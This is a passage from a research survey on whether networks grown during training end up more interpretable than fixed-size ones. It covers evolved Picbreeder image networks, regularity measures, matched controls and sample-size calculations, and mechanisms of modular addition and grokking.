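A function used by Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, makes the difference concrete. The function is |x|, the distance of x from zero, and two small networks can compute it in different ways:

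- The unified network adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), then multiplies the sum by one weight, k.
- The fractured network multiplies ReLU(x) by a and ReLU(−x) by b, then adds the results.

With all three weights at 1, the networks give the same output for every x. Raising k to 1.2 changes the output from 2 to 2.4 at both x = 2 and x = −2. Raising a to 1.2 changes the output at x = 2 but not at x = −2, which breaks the symmetry.

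One neuron in the fractured network here responds to positive numbers and the other to negative numbers. Both are easy to describe and neither is polysemantic, but no single part of the network represents the symmetry. Counting polysemantic neurons could therefore miss much of what distinguishes the two skull networks.

### Is the order there but hidden?

The trained network may also be orderly in a way these pictures don't show, possibly because of its unusual mixture of activation functions. To check this, Kumar and colleagues also trained networks that used only ReLUs. The neurons in these networks show skull shapes, but with erratic fine patterns on top that cancel out by the output.

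The features might also lie along directions that mix several neurons, as in the 45-degree rotation. Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The trained network looked slightly more organized, but still far less organized than the evolved one. The researchers then changed weights along random directions, which is equivalent to rotating a layer at random and changing a single weight. The evolved network still produced meaningful variations, while the trained one still produced distortions.

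This makes a simple rotation an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out all hidden order, because the directions with the most variation may not be the meaningful ones, and if only a few directions are meaningful, a random one would usually miss them.

Testing the networks by changing one weight at a time also favours the evolved network for a reason unrelated to growth. NEAT makes new images partly by changing weights, and visitors keep the images they like, so a network whose weight changes tend to give appealing images is likely to have more descendants. This selection probably favoured ancestors that already did well under the kind of change used in the test.

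### What else differs besides growth

Growth may well have helped. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth came before anything resembling a skull. Neurons added later could build on both. Kumar and colleagues think starting small probably explains part of the result. But the evolved network also drew a series of other images before it drew the skull. A fixed-size network could learn the same series, so the order of a network's tasks is a separate factor from its growth in capacity.

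The search method also differs, since NEAT makes random changes to networks and selection determines which ones are kept. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because they expect evolution toward a single fixed target to produce fractured representations too.

An experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011) supports this view. It used NEAT to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder images, without people guiding the search. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals, so growing and evolving a network evidently doesn't guarantee that it will be compact. Extra size may indicate disorganization, but it isn't a direct measure of it.

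Human choices may have contributed to the networks' order. People tend to like symmetry, so by choosing symmetric images, visitors could have favoured orderly networks without seeing inside them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the images. The rerun was meant to recreate the original's conditions, not the quality of its representations, but someone could now examine the resulting networks to see whether the order depends on human taste.

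What selection favours can affect a network's organization. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) evolved CPPNs under two automatic rewards. The resulting networks were similar in size, but those rewarded for compositional structure recombined their features more. That is close to what they were rewarded for, so it isn't surprising, but it shows that a network's size is a poor guide to how it reuses its parts.

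Picbreeder also had no fixed target. If an egg began to look like a teapot, the visitor could pursue the teapot, so images could develop in whatever direction the existing parts made easy. The trained network then had to reproduce the finished image, such as the skull, exactly. This gives the evolved network an advantage, because the target is its own output and a compact solution is certain to exist. A fairer test would use an image that neither network had produced.

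Kumar and colleagues show three of the thousands of interesting images that visitors found. They picked weight changes that showed both kinds of network at their best, tried to keep them representative, and published the full set. They also cite Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2018), who found that factored representations were common in Picbreeder. The contrast is therefore unlikely to be limited to these three images, but estimating its average size would require a random sample.

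The table shows which combinations researchers have tried.

| Does the network grow? | What changes the weights? | Fixed target? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mutation; people choose | No | Symmetric, reusable parts |
| Yes | Mutation; a score chooses | Yes | More neurons and connections than the originals |
| No | Gradient descent | Yes | Disorganized patches |
| Yes | Gradient descent | Yes | No known run |
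| No | Mutation; people choose | No | No known run |

In the first missing run, a researcher would train a few neurons on the skull by gradient descent and add more until the network reached the converted architecture. In the second, people would breed images from networks that started with all their neurons, and mutation would change only the weights. Comparing each run with its nearest neighbour in the table would isolate the effect of growth much better than comparing the original pair.

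### More regular neurons without growth

Kumar and colleagues couldn't train the skull's original wiring, but *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports partial success with the layered version. They kept the weights of 0 and 1 that encode the evolved wiring, randomized the others and trained those by gradient descent. Many of the neurons became roughly symmetric, but the result was fragile and never matched the evolved original. Some of the order therefore seems to come from the final wiring, which a fixed-size network can have from the start of training. Growth may still have been a good way to find that wiring.

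Do and colleagues also obtained more orderly networks by shrinking them. Their method compares the pictures of all the neurons in a layer, removes one neuron from each pair whose pictures are similar enough, retrains the network and repeats. In the skull network, this cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343 and left clearer shapes with consistent symmetry. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights didn't produce comparable order, so having fewer weights isn't enough to produce it.

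The clearest evidence that growth isn't necessary comes from Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, published in November. They trained the butterfly network at a fixed size, together with a second network that they call a *unified factored organizer* (UFO). The organizer is an autoencoder that squeezes each neuron's picture into two numbers and tries to redraw the picture from them. The main network minimizes

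total loss = pixel error + λ × redrawing error

where λ is 0 for the first 1,000 steps and rises to 0.1 by step 5,000. Regular pictures are easier to compress, so the second term rewards regularity.

Sheppard and colleagues rescale every picture to the same variance, because otherwise the main network could reduce the redrawing error by shrinking its activations. They also train the organizer only on the quarter of each picture's pixels that it redraws best. Training it on all the pixels might adapt it to the irregular patterns that it should discourage.

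The neurons of the successful networks are more often symmetric than those of an ordinary trained network, and some show prominent parts of the butterfly. In a second version, which compresses a whole layer's activations at one pixel into four numbers, many neurons emphasize the butterfly's main shape. The architecture of these networks was fixed from the start, so growth isn't necessary for more regular representations.

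The result varied with the seed, and the evidence for it is visual. Both versions also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary network did. This is understandable because, at λ = 0.1, reducing the redrawing error by 0.1 offsets up to 0.01 of extra pixel error in the loss. The first version also produced many redundant neurons, which could make circuits larger even if each neuron is easier to describe. Because this loss rewards regular neurons directly, the experiment doesn't show whether growth would encourage them without such a reward.

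Sheppard and colleagues also used organizers on a small transformer that was learning division modulo 97. Across eight seeds, the best version reduced the median number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems from 98,000 to 8,000. This suggests that organizers help the network learn, but the experiment didn't test legibility.

### Resistance to forgetting

Lehman and Stanley, also in November 2026, asked whether unified representations make networks less likely to forget. In the |x| task, they repeatedly trained a network towards a new slope and back, using only inputs of zero or above, then tested it on negative inputs. In a unified network like the one above, changing k moves both sides together, so restoring the slope on one side restores it on the other.

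Hand-built unified networks forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch, and evolved image networks had a similar advantage over trained ones. The advantage depended on the new pattern suiting the representation. Even a change of slope could break the symmetry if it was too large. For the skull, Lehman and Stanley relied on a weight already known to open the mouth in the evolved network's image, so the test particularly favored that network.

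In a further experiment, training new networks to imitate the unified representations also reduced forgetting. Neither these networks nor the hand-built ones had evolved, so the benefit seems to come from the representation itself rather than the evolutionary history that first produced it.

### Putting numbers on regularity

A comparison across many seeds needs a measure that doesn't rely on judging neurons by eye. Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 honours thesis by Kevin Xu that applies *total variation* to the activations of image networks. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so erratic fine detail raises it. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has total variation 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has total variation 1.

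But total variation measures smoothness, not symmetry. The symmetric row 1, 0, 0, 1 has a total variation of 2, while the asymmetric row 0, 0, 1, 1 scores better, with 1. So a neuron that drew a smooth half of a skull could score better than one that drew the whole skull. Comparing each picture with its mirror image would measure symmetry more directly, but it would miss every other kind of regularity.

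Do and colleagues instead score the effects of weight changes. They add 0.5 to one non-zero weight at a time and use a vision-language model to check whether the image still shows the same thing. The score is the share of weights that pass this check. It was 0 for all three Picbreeder images after standard pruning methods and above 0 after their own method, though as low as 0.05 for the skull. Better optimizers raised the score.

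These numbers call for caution. In the prompt printed in the appendix, the question is whether the image has changed meaningfully, so "yes" would mean the opposite of what it means in the main text. Do and colleagues say that the scores agree with the neuron pictures, so they probably counted the answers as intended. Another problem is that a weight that does nothing passes the test.

The score also depends on the scale of the weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If the outgoing weight was 1, adding 0.5 to it before the rescaling increases the neuron's effect by half. After the rescaling, the weight is 0.1, and adding 0.5 makes the effect six times as large. Growth methods that leave old and new weights at different scales could therefore change this score without changing how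 the network works.

Depth also had a large effect, with the score peaking at a different depth for each image. For the skull, the best depth was 12 layers, and the order disappeared with 11 or 13. A comparison between grown and fixed-size networks would therefore have to match depth exactly. Kumar and colleagues had wondered whether learning many images might lead a network to unify its representations. Do and colleagues trained one network on all three Picbreeder images and saw no such order, but three images are far too few to answer the question.

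A smaller experiment by Do and colleagues gives a reason to start with a narrow network. They trained networks to combine three stripe patterns, with ten random starts for each width and depth. The share of runs in which first-layer neurons specialized in single patterns was highest at six neurons per layer and fell as the layers got wider. Similarly, in the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the share of monosemantic neurons peaked at about one neuron per feature.

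Do and colleagues also offer a proof that such solutions become rarer with width, but the proof fails as printed. For three patterns and two layers, their upper limit on the share of orderly solutions rises from 0.56 at width 6 to 0.95 at width 60. The experimental trend doesn't depend on the proof, but every network in the experiments had a fixed width. No one has tested whether a network that specialized at six neurons would stay specialized as it grew to 60.

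## What must be held equal, and how many runs are needed

A network grown from six to 60 neurons per layer can be compared with a fixed-size network that has 60 neurons per layer, but this matches only their final size. The two can still differ in how many of their neurons contribute to the output, how much data they were trained on, how much computation their training took and how well they perform. Matching some of these makes it impossible to match others.

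### Same architecture, different number of working neurons

The grown network's final architecture has to match the fixed-size network's in depth, the width of each layer, activation functions and number of non-zero weights, because size alone can change how interpretable a network is.

Even then, the number of active neurons can differ greatly. Jin and Li trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons on a long series of small image-recognition tasks. With the Adam optimizer, 94% of the neurons in the second layer were inactive late in training, which left about 18 active. Jin and Li also took the same network partway through training and let its neurons divide and die from then on. It shrank to about 200 neurons per layer, but only 6% of its second layer was inactive. That left roughly 190 active neurons, about ten times as many as in the second layer of the larger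 network.

It seems better to match the networks' architecture than their number of active neurons. If growth keeps more neurons in use and this makes them easier or harder to read, then growth has changed legibility, and matching the active count might hide that effect. It would also help to report the active count beside every legibility score and check whether grown and fixed-size networks with similar counts still differ.

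### Half the training at half the size

Matching both data and compute is harder because a small network uses less compute per training step. Suppose a fixed-size network trains for 100,000 steps and uses one unit of compute on each. A grown network has half as many weights for the first part of its training, so it uses about half a unit on each of those steps.

| Network | Steps at half size | Steps at full size | Data seen | Compute used |
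|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size | 0 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Grown, same data | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100% | 75% |
| Grown, same compute, extra steps at the end | 50,000 | 75,000 | 125% | 100% |
| Grown, same compute, growth still at the halfway point | 66,667 | 66,667 | 133% | 100% |
| Grown, new neurons trained for as long as the fixed-size network's | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150% | 125% |

The grown network can match the fixed-size one on data or on compute, but not on both. Either way, its new neurons get fewer than 100,000 steps of training. That could matter a lot, since the number of monosemantic neurons can keep rising after the loss has levelled off.

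The conflict gets worse if "half size" means half the width, because halving the width of two neighbouring layers leaves a quarter of the weights between them. The same-data run would then use only about 62.5% of the compute. In practice, Yu and colleagues doubled the width of parts of their language models halfway through training and cut compute by up to 35%.

An experiment should therefore report two comparisons, one at equal data and one at equal compute. The grown network uses less compute in the first and sees more data in the second. If it is more interpretable in both, neither difference alone can explain the result.

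Researchers also need to say what they count as compute. *NGN* (Li, 2026) describes a method that learns a network's size during training, but its experiments create all the candidate units at the start and switch them on gradually. The computer may therefore do the work of a full-size network from the first step, even though few units affect the output at first. Running time is a separate measure, and Jin and Li's networks took about 1.2 times as long per update as ordinary networks with the same number of live neurons.

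### Comparing across a range of losses

Networks trained with equal data or equal compute can still differ in loss, and that difference can be mistaken for an effect of growth. Suppose 40% of neurons are monosemantic in grown networks with a loss of 2.0, and 44% are in fixed-size networks with a loss of 1.9. If fixed-size networks trained for less time, to a loss of 2.0, also have 40%, then the difference in performance explains the whole gap.

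Training both kinds of network for several lengths of time and plotting legibility against loss can show whether they differ in legibility at the same loss. Each run needs a complete learning-rate schedule, because a network stopped partway through a longer run usually has a higher loss than one whose learning rate has fallen. Two curves that stay apart wherever their losses overlap are much better evidence of a difference than a single pair of points.

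Selecting individual runs with matching losses is riskier. If grown networks usually have higher losses, this will pair unusually good grown runs with unusually poor fixed-size ones.

Li plotted the error of grown networks against their final number of units, and did the same for fixed-size networks trained from scratch. Over 50 seeds, the two curves nearly coincided, with the fixed-size networks typically having slightly lower error. A legibility study could use the same design with a legibility score in place of the error.

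When the networks are measured also matters. *SoftModel* (2026), which describes a network that keeps growing while in use, trains both networks to a plateau before each comparison and excludes checkpoints too close to a structural change. It also reports the size ratio with every favourable result. In four runs, the grown network took a lasting lead only once it was between 1.5 and 4.3 times the size of the fixed-size one, so those leads are weak evidence about growth order.

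### Control runs

A growth step usually does more than add neurons, so a difference in interpretability could have several explanations even when the networks are well matched. Each control in the table tests one of them.

| Control run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Fixed-size network of the final size | Size alone produces the result |
| Fixed-size network of the peak size | Having more neurons for a while produces it, even if the network later loses them |
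| Final architecture retrained from scratch | Growth found a good arrangement of widths and connections, which would work just as well without growth |
| Fixed-size network with the same learning-rate and optimizer resets at the same steps | The resets matter, not the new neurons |
| Larger network pruned to the same size | Any change of size during training has this effect |
| Growth at the same times, with randomly chosen units | The number and timing of changes matter, not the rule that selects the units |
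| Fixed-size network trained in a nested order | Ranking the neurons is enough, without adding them at different times |

If the researcher plans every growth step in advance, retraining the final architecture from scratch is the same as training a fixed-size network of the final size. The two differ when the method chooses the layer widths or connections itself. Lillo and Cheney's grown networks lost their accuracy advantage when retrained from scratch, so the architecture didn't cause that advantage.

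The peak-size control matters only for networks that also shrink. In one of Jin and Li's experiments, the network grew from 900 neurons to 1,488 on average and then fell to 1,230. A fixed-size network with 1,230 neurons would never have had the extra 258 neurons that the grown network had at its peak.

A fixed-size network has no new neurons, so the experimenter must choose which ones to reset in the reset control. A sensible choice is to pick as many neurons as the growth step would have added, then clear their optimizer memory and raise their learning rate at that step. This control is probably important because Jin and Li triple the learning rate for a new neuron's incoming weights, and Jermyn and colleagues found that higher learning rates alone could produce many more monosemantic neurons.

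A pruned network starts larger than its final size and shrinks to it. If grown and pruned networks differ from fixed-size ones in the same direction, starting small is unlikely to be the reason. Changing size, or selecting which neurons to keep, would be a better explanation.

For the random-choice control, Jin and Li repeated each run with the same number of neurons dividing and dying at every check, but chose those neurons at random. In one experiment with Adam, random choice removed the whole gain. Their rule reached about 95% accuracy, while random choice and the ordinary network both stayed near 94%. In another experiment, one version of their rule beat ordinary networks by more than a point but random choice by only 0.15 points, so most of that gain came from replacing neurons, regardless of which ones.

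In nested training, all the neurons exist from the first step and have a fixed order. At each step, the researcher draws a number k and uses only the first k neurons. The first neuron takes part in every step and the last in very few, so the early ones should learn the most useful features. Li ranks units more gradually, giving each one half the influence of the one before it. If a nested network were as interpretable as a grown one, researchers could get the benefit without adding neurons during training.

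It isn't obvious how to choose a fair learning rate for all of these networks. Jin and Li tuned the ordinary network separately at every size, testing 12 learning rates in two of their three experiments. Mallik and colleagues warn that retuning at every width can make a growth method look good when the gains come from better settings, so they scale the settings from small to large networks by a fixed rule. Tuning for the lowest loss can also confound a comparison of interpretability, because it can give the two kinds of network different learning rates, which could itself change how many neurons are monosemantic. It would be safest to run the main comparison twice, once with each network's best learning rate and once with a shared one.

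### How recent comparisons handled this

Jin and Li's controls are unusually thorough, and their results show why the design should account for the choice of optimizer. On a series of 2,000 tasks, their networks beat ordinary networks of both the final and the peak size by 0.8 to 1.6 points with Adam, but at best tied them with plain gradient descent.

The number of duplicate neurons also depended on the optimizer. When new neurons started as slightly noisy copies and the network was trained with plain gradient descent, 36% of the established neurons in the second layer and 42% in the third came to respond almost identically to another neuron. Under Adam, at most 9% did. Researchers who used only one optimizer could therefore easily mistake its effect on copies for an effect of growth.

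*Growing Neural Networks* (Radhakrishnan, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear advantage for growth at equal final size. On the first task, fitting a simple curve, networks that had five hidden neurons throughout ended with about five times the average loss of networks grown to five, over 200 trials. Grown networks also did better on a harder curve and on a task with spirals, over 100 trials each.

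The advantage depended on timing. Networks that grew quickly performed like fixed-size ones, and those still small at the end of training did worse. In one set of tests, growth helped most when the network reached full size just as training finished. This complicates a study of interpretability, because the last neurons added get little training under the schedule that performs best.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues matched passes through the data but not compute. A fivefold difference in loss would also make those first networks unsuitable for comparing legibility, however closely their sizes match. Li's nearly identical curves, from another small curve-fitting task, suggest that the advantage depends on details of the method and task.

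*Neuron-Level Architecture Growth* (Mounir, Douka and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with 34,596 training runs. The networks use electrical signals from the brain to classify which movement a person is imagining. One grown design scored 2.9 points higher than its fixed-size reference when trained and tested on the same recording session. The median standard deviation between seeds was 4.4 points, so the gain was visible only after averaging over 324 people.

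The two networks differed in size, though. The grown network had a median width of 26 filters, compared with 40 for the reference, and 0.57 times as many parameters. They also ran on different code. Training a fixed-size network with 26 filters, using the same code as the grown network, would show how much of the gain came from growing. Despite having fewer parameters, the grown network took longer to train, with a typical run lasting 22 seconds compared with 14 for the reference.

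None of these studies measured interpretability. Jin and Li came closest when they silenced neurons one at a time to see which kind of image each mattered for. But they did this to find out which neurons their rule removed, not whether neurons in grown networks had clearer roles than those in ordinary ones.

### When starting from a smaller model pays

*Warm-starting* means starting a larger model from the weights of a trained smaller one, so it amounts to growth in a single step. Mallik and colleagues studied when this beats training the larger model from scratch. Doubling the parameter count gave the most reliable gains, and the gains were largest with at most about 20 training tokens per parameter.

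Training from scratch did at least as well as growing a smaller network once the growth factor passed a certain limit. For a model with 135 million parameters, Mallik and colleagues estimated this limit at about sevenfold for one compute budget and sixfold for a larger one. With copying in the style of Chen and colleagues, the limits were about fivefold and fourfold.

These estimates leave out the compute used to train the small model. When Mallik and colleagues included it, warm-starting was useful over a smaller range and had no advantage at the two largest budgets. To match compute, a legibility study has to count that early training too.

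The limit could help in choosing networks to compare, because near it the warm-started and ordinary models have about the same loss. But large growth factors may also erase any effect of growth on interpretability. As the factor rose, the weights of warm-started models increasingly resembled those of models trained from scratch in measures such as their size and effective rank. Although these aren't measures of legibility, they suggest that a test with tenfold growth could miss an effect that doubling would reveal, so doubling seems the better place to start.

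### How many runs

The number of runs depends on how large the effect is compared with the variation between seeds. Let d be the difference between the two group averages, divided by the standard deviation between seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16/d²

runs. That gives 16 runs per group for d = 1, 64 for d = 0.5 and 256 for d = 0.25. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the 5% level and 0.84 the 80% chance.

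If the share of monosemantic neurons varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, detecting a difference of 4 points takes 16 runs per group, and detecting 2 points takes 64. Mounir and colleagues' gain was 2.9, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Detecting a legibility effect that is equally large relative to its standard deviation would take about 37 runs per group. With five runs per group, a common number in this field, researchers are likely to detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more.

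Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. Jin and Li gave the grown and ordinary networks with the same seed the same sequence of tasks and analysed the difference within each pair. If the scores within pairs have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed is about 16(1 − ρ)/d², so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs compared with unpaired runs. It would be unwise to count on this saving, because grown and fixed-size networks may train so differently that sharing a seed hardly matters.

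*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate how much these differences vary, then calculating how many seeds the full study needs. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate. If the differences are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 1.8 times the pilot's estimate, which would more than triple the number of runs needed. It therefore makes sense to plan for more variation than the pilot shows.

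*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018), a tutorial on comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms, warns that a statistical test's error rates can be wrong when the data violate its assumptions. Legibility scores might well violate them. Toy models of superposition tend to settle into one of a few arrangements, so their scores could form separate clumps.

The sample size is the number of trained networks, not the number of neurons. Sixteen networks with 256 neurons each contain 4,096 neurons, but the sample size is still 16 because neurons that trained together aren't independent. Mounir and colleagues followed the same principle when they averaged over seeds and sessions before testing and treated each person as one observation.

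Scoring too few neurons per network can also increase the number of networks needed. If 40% of the neurons in a large layer are monosemantic, estimating that percentage from a random sample of 100 adds a sampling standard deviation of about 4.9 points. Combined with a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, the total is 6.3 points, and the experiment needs 2.5 times as many networks. When scoring a neuron takes less work than training a network, it is better to score more neurons.

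To support the conclusion that growth order has no effect, the researcher has to choose the smallest difference that would matter and show that the whole plausible range is within that distance of zero in both directions. A non-significant result isn't enough. Jin and Li used a one-sided version of this test for accuracy, counting a network as "not worse" only if the lower end of its 95% interval was above −0.5 points. For a two-sided test, if there really is no difference, about 17/d² runs per group give an 80% chance of showing this, where d is now the smallest difference that matters. At d = 0.5, that is 69 runs per group.

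### Choosing the measures in advance

With three measures of legibility, a researcher has three chances of a false positive. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about 14% if the measures are independent. The Holm correction, which Mounir and colleagues applied to nine comparisons, keeps the overall chance at 5%. For three measures it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
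2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/3, or about 0.017.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/2 = 0.025, and if that passes too, compare the last with 0.05.
4. Stop at the first failure and treat the remaining results as non-significant.

Suppose the p-values are 0.010 for modularity, 0.030 for polysemanticity and 0.040 for circuit size. Only modularity passes, although all three are below 0.05. An 80% chance of detecting a difference at the strictest threshold requires about 21/d² runs per group, which at d = 0.5 is 84 runs instead of 64.

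A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it covers every measure the researcher tried. Someone who tests ten versions of a modularity score and reports only the best has still made ten comparisons. Before the main runs, the researcher should write down exactly how each measure is scored, the layers it covers, the cut-off for calling a neuron monosemantic and the rule for merging duplicates. They should also set the number of runs in advance, because adding seeds until a result becomes significant also raises the false-positive rate.

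Jin and Li offer a good example of this. They made all their tuning decisions on one set of seeds, froze them, and drew their conclusions from new seeds. They disclose that they added one of their three rules for judging the networks after seeing some results. They also defined in advance which runs counted as invalid, such as those that outgrew the available memory. A legibility study would need a similar rule, since dropping failed runs afterwards could favour whichever kind of network fails more often.

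Training a grown network and all seven controls 84 times each would take 672 runs for a single growth method, task and training length. That is manageable for networks as small as those of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, but not for large language models. Researchers can save compute by training the grown and final-size networks first and adding the other controls only if a difference appears, provided they commit to that plan in advance too.

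## Test tasks with known answers, and an experiment that could decide

Good controls can show that grown and fixed-size networks differ, but to judge which are easier to interpret, researchers also need some idea of how a good solution works internally. They have this for a few artificial tasks but mostly lack it for language.

| Setting | Is the right answer inside the network known? | What a legible solution looks like | Suitable measure | What it can't show |
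|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse synthetic features | Yes, the researcher generates the features | One neuron per feature | Feature capacity, or each neuron's share of response to one feature | How features combine into circuits |
| Boolean formulas | Yes, the researcher writes the clauses | One neuron, or a small group, per clause | Share of a neuron's weight on one clause; circuit size per clause | Whether order matters when many solutions are equally good |
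| Modular addition | Largely | A few frequencies, with one frequency per neuron | Share of a neuron's activity at one frequency | Whether the result carries over to tasks without such neat mathematics |
| Single-image networks | Partly; the image's symmetries and parts are visible | Neurons that draw whole parts and share symmetries | Neuron pictures, mirror symmetry, effects of weight changes | How a network handles many different inputs |
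| Small language models | Mostly not | Neurons and circuits that let a judge predict behaviour | Blind descriptions; circuit size at fixed task loss | Whether an unclear result is the network's fault or the method's |

The smallest useful test may be a task that *Let Me Grok for You* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used for another purpose. An input has two informative numbers, each either 1 or −1, and thousands of small noise values. The answer is the product of the two informative numbers, so a network has to recognise four combinations. The paper proves that three ReLU neurons without biases can't exceed 75% accuracy. Its three-neuron networks that reached about 75% had each learned three of the four combinations. Adding a fourth neuron would show whether the new neuron learns the missing combination or disturbs the other three. The task would make a good pilot, but it leaves little room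 for different solutions.

### How a network adds on a circle

Modular addition wraps round, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add the numbers 0 to 112 in this way. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it isn't told that 5 comes after 4. It learned to do the following:

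1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and store the angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa). The *frequency* k is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle.
2. Add the two angles with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
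4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the results and choose the answer with the highest total.

One frequency is enough in theory but leaves a very small margin. At frequency 14, moving eight numbers along makes almost one full turn (14 × 8 = 112), so an answer wrong by eight scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer wrong by eight scores about 1.4.

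This solution is visible in individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output severely worsened performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The neurons also form groups by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affect the output almost entirely at that frequency. Researchers can therefore check polysemanticity, modularity and circuits against a known answer.

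Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It fitted these early but answered new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as *grokking*. The circular solution formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, and the network then shed what it had memorized. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely tracked a mechanism during training. In a study of growth, a network measured too early could look disorganized just because it hasn't finished shedding what it memorized.

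### Competition between frequencies

Many sets of frequencies solve the task equally well, so something else determines which ones a network uses. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied this in networks with a trainable *embedding*, a table that gives each number its own list of values. A random embedding contains a little of every frequency. During training, all but three to five frequencies decayed almost to zero.

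Frequencies that started stronger or grew faster early on were more likely to survive. The correlation between starting strength and survival rate was 0.85, and when Ding and colleagues made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it survived nearly every time. More frequencies survived in larger embeddings, and fewer survived as weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) increased from a low level.

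This makes modular addition a good test of growth order. Suppose a half-size network has learned to use three frequencies before it gains new neurons. The other frequencies have almost disappeared from the embedding that the new neurons receive as input, so these neurons will probably use the same three. A fixed-size network has all its neurons while every frequency is still available, so it might use more. Researchers would then have fewer frequencies to explain in the grown network, with more neurons for each. Ding and colleagues suggest that extra frequencies may make a network more robust but harder to interpret.

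He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a reason to expect less effect. In their networks, each number has its own input line instead of a trainable embedding. When the starting weights are small, frequencies compete separately inside each neuron, and neurons hardly affect each other early in training. The frequency that wins starts out strong and has well-aligned incoming and outgoing waves. If neurons remained this independent later in training, it would matter little when each one was added. But by the time a late neuron is added, other neurons have already reduced the error, and the analysis of early training doesn't cover that case.

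The architecture therefore matters. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that networks with one hidden layer and separate input lines learn all the possible frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or more layers reduces the number to a handful. If a network learns every frequency, growth order can't change which ones it learns, so a network with a trainable embedding is a better test.

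Researchers can also control the order in which a network is expected to learn parts of a task. In a variant used in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the inputs contain three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learns them one after another, strongest first. Researchers could add neurons just before or just after the network is expected to learn each wave and see which neurons learn it.

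Adding neurons one at a time carries a risk, though. Memana (2026) proves in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a lone ReLU neuron can switch off permanently or memorize a single input pair instead of settling on one frequency. The probability of this from random starting weights is above zero but could be very small. The proof covers only a one-neuron network without weight decay, so it gives a reason to add neurons in batches but doesn't show that neurons added one at a time usually fail.

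### Same task, different solutions

Networks can also solve modular addition by averaging the two numbers' positions instead of adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Pizza and the one described above the Clock. Averaging fails when the two positions are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network needs several frequencies to handle these cases.

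Zhong and colleagues distinguish the Pizza and Clock methods by how much the network's confidence in the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs. Their score, *distance irrelevance*, was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network. If grown networks used one method and fixed-size networks the other, a gap in circuit size might reflect the choice of method. That would still be an effect of growth, but it wouldn't show that grown networks implement the same method more clearly.

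Even networks that use the same method can spread it over very different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured this with the *participation ratio*:

PR = (Σⱼ aⱼ)² / (n Σⱼ aⱼ²)

Here aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights and n is the number of neurons. Two neurons with sizes 3 and 1 have a participation ratio of 16/20, or 0.8, equivalent to 1.6 equally used neurons. With ordinary training, a 256-neuron layer had the equivalent of about 154 equally used neurons. Giving every neuron's incoming weights a gradient of the same size raised this to 254. The network still used the same circular method, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

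Sager and colleagues explain that a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large enough compared with other parts of its update, such as weight decay. New neurons often have weak gradients, as Lillo and Cheney found, so weight decay could push them out of use whatever they might have learned. Most of the concentration happened after the network fit the training examples and before it generalized to new ones, so a growth step before that period could have quite different results from one after it.

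### Transformers with planted circuits

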